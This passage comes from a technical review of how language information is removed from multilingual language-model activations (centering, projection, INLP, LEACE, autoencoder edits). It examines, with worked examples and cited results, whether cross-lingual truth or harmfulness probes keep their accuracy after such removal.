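But the theorem's guarantee covers only the data used to compute the means. Punglia and colleagues computed the means from MATH, then trained the classifiers on 200 MGSM problems and tested them on 50 others in each round. The projection makes the MATH means equal, but the MGSM means can still differ in directions that it didn't remove. The two datasets differ in difficulty, topic and type of translation, all of which could affect the offset between two languages. For DIFFPCA, or with fewer than ten directions, the theorem doesn't guarantee equal means even on MATH.

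This explanation is an inference, since Punglia and colleagues don't report the MGSM means after projection. It is plausible partly because a classifier can use even a tiny leftover difference between languages if that difference is large compared with the variation around it. If two languages are 0.1 apart along an axis where each varies by only 0.01, the classifier can separate them perfectly, even though the axis contributes almost nothing to the length of the activations.

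A systematic difference between the datasets is a more likely explanation for the results than random error in the MATH means. If activations were normally distributed, with 3,584 dimensions and 7,500 texts per mean, the random error left after subtraction would let even an ideal classifier tell two languages apart only about 69% of the time.

If one computed the means from the same 200 MGSM problems that train the classifier, the languages' training means would be exactly equal after projection. Logistic regression with its usual penalty on large weights would then set all the weights to zero, and accuracy would drop to chance, about 9%. But that result would follow from the theorem for almost any model, and it wouldn't show that the projection removes language from new text. Chance accuracy is informative only if the classifier and the projection were fitted on different texts. Ravfogel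 and colleagues similarly warn that INLP assumes its training data come from the same distribution as the data it will later process.

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) also applied an eraser to a new dataset. They fitted LEACE on 2,560 sentences in each of twelve languages, then plotted sentences from another collection. In Llama-3.1-8B, sentences in the twelve languages mixed together after the erasure, while those in six other languages still formed loose clusters. So the erasure carried over to new text better than to new languages. This doesn't conflict with the results on MGSM, because a two-dimensional plot can hide small differences that a classifier would find.

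An eraser can also become outdated. When Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the model and refitted LEACE, the new eraser's main directions were on average 40 degrees away from the old ones. A monitor that relies on a stored projection would need that projection refitted after each round of training.

Moving to a different layer is unlikely to avoid the problem. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that language identity can be recovered from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, including the middle ones, and that language remained the main factor organizing sentence vectors even when the sentences had the same content.

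For a cross-lingual probe, though, complete removal is a stricter standard than necessary. A retrained language classifier searches all the remaining directions for any trace of language. A truth probe has fixed weights, and its threshold is wrong only if the leftover difference between languages lies along those weights. The relevant quantity for Thai is

((I − UUᵀ)w)·(μ_th − μ_en)

measured on new texts with the same mix of classes in both languages. If it is small compared with the gap between true and false statements, the English threshold will suit Thai, even if a classifier can still identify Thai every time. Punglia and colleagues didn't test a probe for any concept other than language, so their results leave this open.

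### Projection during generation

Punglia and colleagues also applied the projection while Qwen2.5-7B solved the MGSM problems. They tried 37 configurations that reduced the language component in the middle layers and amplified it in the upper ones. The most accurate one raised the share of correct answers from 62.80% to 65.75%, but the share of responses in the requested language fell from 99.82% to 80.58%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.62% to 53.82%.

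Giving the model worked examples in English instead of the problem's language had a similar effect without editing activations. Across nine languages, accuracy rose by 1.78 points and the share of responses in the requested language fell by 64.71 points. The gain from projection may therefore come from pushing the model towards a language it solves problems in more easily.

Deleting a single direction worked better than deleting ten. It raised the share of answers that were correct and in the requested language to 64.22%, a gain of 1.60 percentage points, but Punglia and colleagues chose this configuration on the same 250 problems they used to evaluate it.

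## Does removing language information also remove the concept?

Centering subtracts the same vector from all of a language's activations, so it preserves any differences between two Thai texts, for example. Projection removes every activation's component along the chosen directions, including any part of the concept that lies along them. How much this harms a probe depends on which directions encode the concept and how noisy the remaining directions are.

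### What centering keeps and discards

Subtracting the Thai mean from two Thai activations does not change the difference between them, and anyone who has stored the mean can add it back. A probe trained on centered Thai activations therefore reaches the same accuracy on Thai as one trained on the raw activations.

Centering can discard a real difference between languages, though. Suppose 1% of English messages are harmful and 10% of Swahili messages are. A good harmfulness probe should then give Swahili messages a higher average score. If each language's mean comes from its own traffic, centering makes the two averages equal, which hides the difference and misplaces the threshold. Estimating the means from translations of the same texts avoids this problem. Subtracting them then removes only the language offset, so Swahili traffic can still score higher on average.

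Subtracting each language's mean activation also removes a shortcut from a probe trained on several languages. If a higher share of the Thai statements are true, for example, the probe can gain accuracy by scoring anything that looks Thai a little higher. Without this shortcut, accuracy may fall on data with the same imbalance, but the lost accuracy came from base rates rather than the content of the statements.

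### How much of the concept does projection delete?

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and Thai activations are offset from English ones by (3, 0). Half of the texts in each language are positive. In both languages, the mean activation for positive texts differs from the mean for negative texts by (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2. The table shows the four class means.

| Texts | Original mean | Centered | First axis projected out |
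|---|---|---|---|
| English, negative | (0, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| English, positive | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.6) |
| Thai, negative | (3, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Thai, positive | (4.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.6) |

Both methods line up the two languages, but centering keeps the classes 2 apart, while projection leaves them 1.6 apart. Projection removes 36% of the squared distance between the classes (1.2² out of 2²).

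In general, if δ is the difference between the class means and the columns of U are the deleted directions, the deleted share is

‖Uᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

The share of the concept difference that is deleted is 0% if the difference is at right angles to every deleted direction and 100% if it lies entirely in their span. Deleting ten random directions out of 3,584 would remove about 0.3% on average. If deleting ten language directions removed a much larger share, that would show that the concept and language overlap.

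The deleted share measures only lost distance, while lost accuracy also depends on how much activations vary within each class. The next table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe in the example before and after projection, assuming normally distributed activations and independent noise along the two axes.

| Noise on first axis | Noise on second axis | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
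| 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 98.0% | 69.1% |

The deleted share is 36% in every row. In the second row, the first axis was so noisy that the probe barely used it, but in the third row it was the probe's main source of information.

Projection can hurt a probe even when the deleted share is 0. Suppose the first number is noise and the second is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus the same noise. The class means differ only in the second number, but a probe that subtracts the first from the second cancels the noise and makes no mistakes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, deleting the first number lowers the best accuracy to 84%.

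Deleting a large share of the squared class difference can also be harmless if the probe can be retrained. In the earlier four-sentence LEACE example, half of the squared class difference lay along the deleted axis. The other number still gave the meaning perfectly, because the deleted number was the sum of the meaning and a language offset. A retrained probe can switch to that other number, but a frozen English probe can't. Retraining helps only if the remaining numbers carry the same information, and a classifier's ability to identify the language doesn't guarantee this. In the third row of the noise table, the first number separates English from Thai almost perfectly, yet after it is deleted, even the best retrained probe is only 69.1% accurate.

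LEACE deletes the same information as an ordinary projection along the differences between language means. If two activations differ only by a linear combination of those differences, both methods map them to the same point. LEACE also fills in a predicted value for the deleted component, which can help a frozen probe. A retrained probe gains no new information from this value, though it may affect the result if training penalizes large weights.

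### When language and label are correlated

Projection can delete more of the concept if the texts used to find the language directions have different class shares. The difference between the Thai and English means is then

offset + (π_th − π_en)·δ

where π is the share of positives in each language's sample. The second term tilts the estimated language direction towards the concept or away from it. The table shows the result for the same offset of (3, 0) and class difference of (1.2, 1.6).

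| Thai positive share minus English | Share of squared class difference deleted | Distance left between classes | Language offset left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1% | 1.99 | 1.59 |
| −0.4 | 15% | 1.85 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 36% | 1.60 | 0 |
| +0.4 | 54% | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| +0.8 | 67% | 1.15 | 0.92 |

The loss grows when Thai has more positives and shrinks when it has fewer, because with fewer positives the tilt happens to turn the estimated direction away from the concept. In both cases, the projection misses part of the true language offset.

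The danger is greater when the offset is small. With an offset of (0.5, 0) instead of (3, 0), a difference of +0.4 in class shares would raise the deleted share to 88%, and one of −0.4 would raise it to 61%. Offsets tend to be smallest in the middle layers, where probes usually work best, so balanced labels matter most for projections fitted there.

### Why a language classifier can pick up the concept

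Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that methods such as INLP can damage the features a task needs even in favorable conditions. They studied removing attributes such as gender from text classifiers, but the same argument applies when the attribute is language and the task is detecting truth.

They assume that one set of numbers in the activation carries language, another carries truth, and the language numbers alone are enough to identify the language perfectly. A max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from its boundary, will still use the truth numbers to classify language if truth is correlated with language among those examples, because giving truth a little weight pushes them further from the boundary. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same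 solution if training continues long enough.

Four texts are enough to see this. The first number carries language and the second carries truth.

| Text | Original | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| English, true | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| English, false | (2, −1) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| Thai, true | (−2, 1) | (−0.8, 1.6) |
| Thai, false | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |

A classifier that uses only the first number always identifies the language correctly, but the true English text and the false Thai text are only 1 away from its boundary. Weights of 2 on language and 1 on truth put all four texts 1.34 away, so the max-margin classifier uses both numbers. INLP then deletes the direction (2, 1).

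A truth probe that reads the second number originally gave +1 to true texts and −1 to false ones in both languages. After the projection, its scores average −0.6 in English and +0.6 in Thai, so the projection has created a language offset that wasn't there before. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and prove that further rounds of INLP can't undo it. They also prove that each round shrinks the activations as long as it finds a new direction, so enough rounds can delete everything.

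Half of the texts in each language are true in this example, so the problem can occur even with balanced labels. Using language means avoids it here, because the means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and projecting out their difference deletes only the first number. The proof covers classifier-based removal, so it applies to INLP but not directly to LSAR or LEACE. For those two, the main risk is the tilt caused by unequal class shares.

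Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on three real datasets and a synthetic one. On MultiNLI, for example, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They varied how often the task and attribute labels agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. They trained each task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the task label, and removing the attribute should have made little difference.

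On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the task classifier to chance accuracy at every level of correlation except 50%. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On the synthetic data, it fell to 50% even without correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early didn't reliably help. With 80% agreement on the synthetic data, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds, and by then the classifier depended on the unwanted attribute more than it had at the start.

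The task classifiers stayed frozen in these tests, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the task information was gone. The tests also assume that a classifier trained on one value of an attribute doesn't use the attribute, which is doubtful for languages. A truth probe trained only on English, for example, can still give shifted scores on Thai text. A good removal method should therefore change that probe's scores on Thai, so the useful check is to compare the ranking of texts within each language before and after removal to see if it stays the same.

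### The cost of complete invariance

Some methods aim to make the activations of different languages indistinguishable to any classifier, for example by training the model against a classifier that is trained to identify the language. If a concept is more common in one language than another and the method fully succeeds, a probe for that concept must make errors, because it will predict the concept equally often in both languages.

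Suppose 50% of English statements and 80% of Thai statements are true. If the activations have exactly the same distribution in both languages, any probe must label the same share of statements as true in both. If it labels 65% as true, it mislabels at least 15% of statements in each language. A different share can lower this minimum in one language only by raising it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to at least 30 percentage points.

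Centering and LEACE don't necessarily cause these errors, because they equalize only the means. If the means came from balanced text, 80% of the Thai activations can still lie on the true side of the threshold after centering.

The same argument limits what we can conclude from a language classifier's accuracy after removal. If truth and language are correlated, a classifier can partly predict the language from truth alone. Kumar and colleagues found that after adversarial training on MultiNLI, accuracy at predicting the unwanted attribute stopped falling at roughly the level that the task label alone would allow. Reducing it to chance would have required deleting task information. But they also prove that a classifier can have the same accuracy when features of the attribute remain, so this accuracy doesn't show that the removal worked.

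### Evidence from image captions

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* provides a useful test because it compares removing language directions with removing the same number of random ones. The study used two models that place images and captions in a shared space, and 1,000 images with captions in eleven languages. For each language, it measured how often the caption closest to an image was the right one.

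The table shows the percentage of images matched to the right caption, averaged over six high-resource and five low-resource languages.

| Model and languages | No removal | LEACE | 12 random directions | INLP, 128 directions | 128 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | 44.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
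| SigLIP-2, high-resource | 63.3 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| SigLIP-2, low-resource | 21.7 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 20.4 |

LEACE reduced a language classifier to chance but changed retrieval by at most 1.5 points, about as much as removing random directions did. In all four rows, deleting 128 INLP directions hurt retrieval slightly less than deleting 128 random ones. The language directions therefore seem to carry no more of the content needed to match captions than random directions do. This is reassuring given the theoretical warnings about INLP, but language and content are barely correlated here because captions of the same images have similar content in every language.

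The study also treats the result as evidence that a linear language offset isn't what limits performance in low-resource languages, but the test is weak support for that claim. For a given image, an offset shared by all Swahili captions adds the same amount to each caption's dot product with the image, so it can change their order only through the scaling of vectors to equal length. Removing the offset therefore had little chance to help. This makes the test better suited to our question, because it mainly detects damage to the content.

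A second experiment gives better evidence about the low-resource languages. Three blocks before MetaCLIP-2's output, the researchers replaced the activation of each caption's final token with the activation from the parallel English caption. Average retrieval in the five low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 73.4%. It fell to 7.7% when they used the activation from an unrelated English caption instead. The original activations of the low-resource captions lacked details about their particular images, and no language correction applied to the output could have restored those details.

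Retrieval remains indirect evidence about probes. Finding the right caption among 1,000 draws on many features, such as objects, colours and places, so losing one may hardly matter. A truth probe depends on a single direction, and a projection could remove most of that direction without visibly affecting retrieval.

### Evidence from text embeddings

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, ran tests that come closer to an in-language probe. Their method, paired-residual subspace removal, finds language directions from translations much as DIFFPCA does, but without scaling the differences to length 1. They fitted 14 directions per layer on 1,500 sentences in 15 languages. In LLaMA-2-7B, they removed the last token's component along those directions from layer 17 onward and used the final activation as an embedding of the text.

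With the simplest prompt, removing language information raised the average score on 208 single-language tasks from 43.8 to 51.1. The average also rose in Mistral-7B (from 49.4 to 55.2) and Qwen3-8B (from 51.1 to 54.8). Gains were larger for finding translations, where the Tatoeba score rose from 13.0 to 47.9. Removing random directions barely changed the score on the English tasks (46.80, against 46.82 without removal).

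The gain depended heavily on the kind of task. On English search tasks, the average score more than doubled, from 12.6 to 27.1, but on English classification tasks it rose only from 75.5 to 77.7. Search ranks texts by cosine similarity, which a few large directions can dominate. The classification tasks train a logistic regression on the embeddings, and the regression can learn to give unhelpful directions little weight. A retrained concept probe is similar, so the classification gain of about 2 points is a better guide than the search gain to how much such a probe might improve.

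The classification results also include losses, as this selection shows.

| Language and task | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| English, type of banking question | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| English, toxic comments | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| English, film review sentiment | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Telugu, intent of a spoken command | 28.2 | 37.4 |
| Swahili, intent of a spoken command | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Chinese, sentiment | 68.0 | 67.6 |
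| Indonesian, sentiment | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Russian, subject of a scientific text | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Russian, broader scientific field | 38.2 | 33.8 |

Recognizing the intent of a command improved by 1.6 to 9.2 points in all 15 languages that had a test for it. Indonesian sentiment and both Russian science tasks got worse with all five prompting methods, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Russian, unlike Indonesian, was one of the languages used to find the directions, so poor generalization to new languages can't explain all of the losses. A projection that helps on average can therefore make some concepts harder to read in some languages.

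We can't tell from these results exactly what a single projection before a probe would do. The edits were made inside the model, so later layers computed their activations from altered inputs. Some of the gains and losses may come from that changed computation.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing language. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that the groups no longer contained translations of each other, the English average still rose from 46.8 to 52.3, which is 71% of the gain from the correct groups (46.8 to 54.6). Directions taken from the language means gave only 41% of that gain. Differences between unrelated sentences contain a lot of general variation, so deleting the directions in which activations vary most might explain much of the improvement. Deleting the 14 highest-variance directions, found without language labels, would test this.

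The English average peaked at about 14 deleted directions and then declined as the number rose towards 128. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger subspace starts to include useful meaning.

In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper decline with a different method. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only some of the features active for any one text. They then zeroed the features that were active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language and converted the result back into an embedding. The edit needs a language label for each text.

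They tested this on searches through passages in six or ten languages, where every translation of the right passage counted as correct. The table shows nDCG@20, a ranking score that reaches 1 when all the correct passages come first.

| Edit | Belebele, ten languages | XQuAD, six languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Autoencoder, nothing set to zero | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Features active in at least 99.9% of texts | 0.653 | 0.861 |
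| At least 99.8% | 0.602 | 0.826 |
| At least 99.7% | 0.482 | 0.737 |
| At least 99.5% | 0.087 | 0.204 |

Passing the embeddings through the autoencoder alone made little difference, so nearly all of the gain came from setting features to zero. But lowering the cut-off from 99.9% to 99.5% made the search results almost useless. Setting a feature to zero subtracts a constant, as centering does, if the feature is equally active in every Thai text, but it deletes some of the content if the feature's strength varies with that content. A lower cut-off adds many more features, and evidently enough of them vary with meaning to damage the results.

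The edit doesn't isolate language very cleanly, either. When Kim and colleagues set to zero only the features that were frequent in a single language, the Belebele score fell to 0.518, below the score with no edit. The score improved only when they also removed features that were frequent in several languages. Knowing that such a feature is active is almost no help in identifying which of those languages a text is in, although knowing how strongly it is active might help.

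The results also varied by language and model. With the embedding model multilingual-e5-large, the Belebele score for Chinese queries rose from 0.340 to 0.695, but the score for Russian queries hardly changed (0.274 to 0.277). With jina-embeddings-v3, the Belebele average rose only from 0.540 to 0.543.

Because the search pool always mixed languages, a higher score doesn't show that the edit preserved distinctions within a language. For a Chinese query, irrelevant Chinese passages took up an average of 17 of the top 20 results before the edit and about 5 after it. Making room for correct passages in other languages could improve the score even if the embeddings lost some detail that separates one Chinese passage from another.

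### Testing a concept probe before and after removal

A direct test would train a concept probe in each language and compare its performance before and after the removal:

1. Translate a labelled dataset and have native speakers check that the labels still hold. Give every language the same share of positives, and keep all translations of an item on the same side of the split between training and test data.
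2. Estimate the language means or directions from separate texts, also with equal class shares.
3. Train a probe in each language on its raw activations. Test it on raw and then on edited activations without retraining. This is the frozen probe.
4. Train a new probe in each language on the edited activations and test it on edited activations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of random directions, using several random draws, and with the same number of highest-variance directions.
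6. Report AUROC and accuracy for each language, along with the deleted share of the class difference.

Both controls in step 5 are necessary. Removing ten random directions deletes so little of a large model's activations that removing almost any meaningful set of directions will do more damage. Removing the highest-variance directions shows how much damage comes from deleting a large part of the activations, whether or not that part concerns language.

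| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The probe made little use of the deleted directions |
| Accuracy falls, AUROC doesn't | No change | The projection moved the scores relative to the threshold |
| AUROC falls | No change | Other directions carry the same information, but the old probe doesn't use them properly |
| AUROC falls | AUROC falls more than with either control | The language directions carried information about the concept |

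Centering can't change a frozen linear probe's AUROC within a language, and a retrained probe should do as well as before. If either result changes noticeably, the code or the training procedure probably has a mistake.

The test should also include the English probe's accuracy on the other languages, since a small loss of information may be worth a large gain in transfer. The share of the gap recovered should be calculated using in-language accuracy on the raw activations. Suppose projection raises the English probe's accuracy on Thai from 70% to 80% but lowers a retrained Thai probe's accuracy from 88% to 84%. The projection has closed 56% of the gap between 70% and 88%. Using 84% as the in-language accuracy would raise that figure to 71%, making the correction look better because it had damaged the concept.

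Detecting a small loss in accuracy takes many test items. If editing changes whether the probe is right on 5% of the test items, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.65 percentage points with 1,200 items. Distinguishing a one-point loss from no loss would take about 2,000 items per language.
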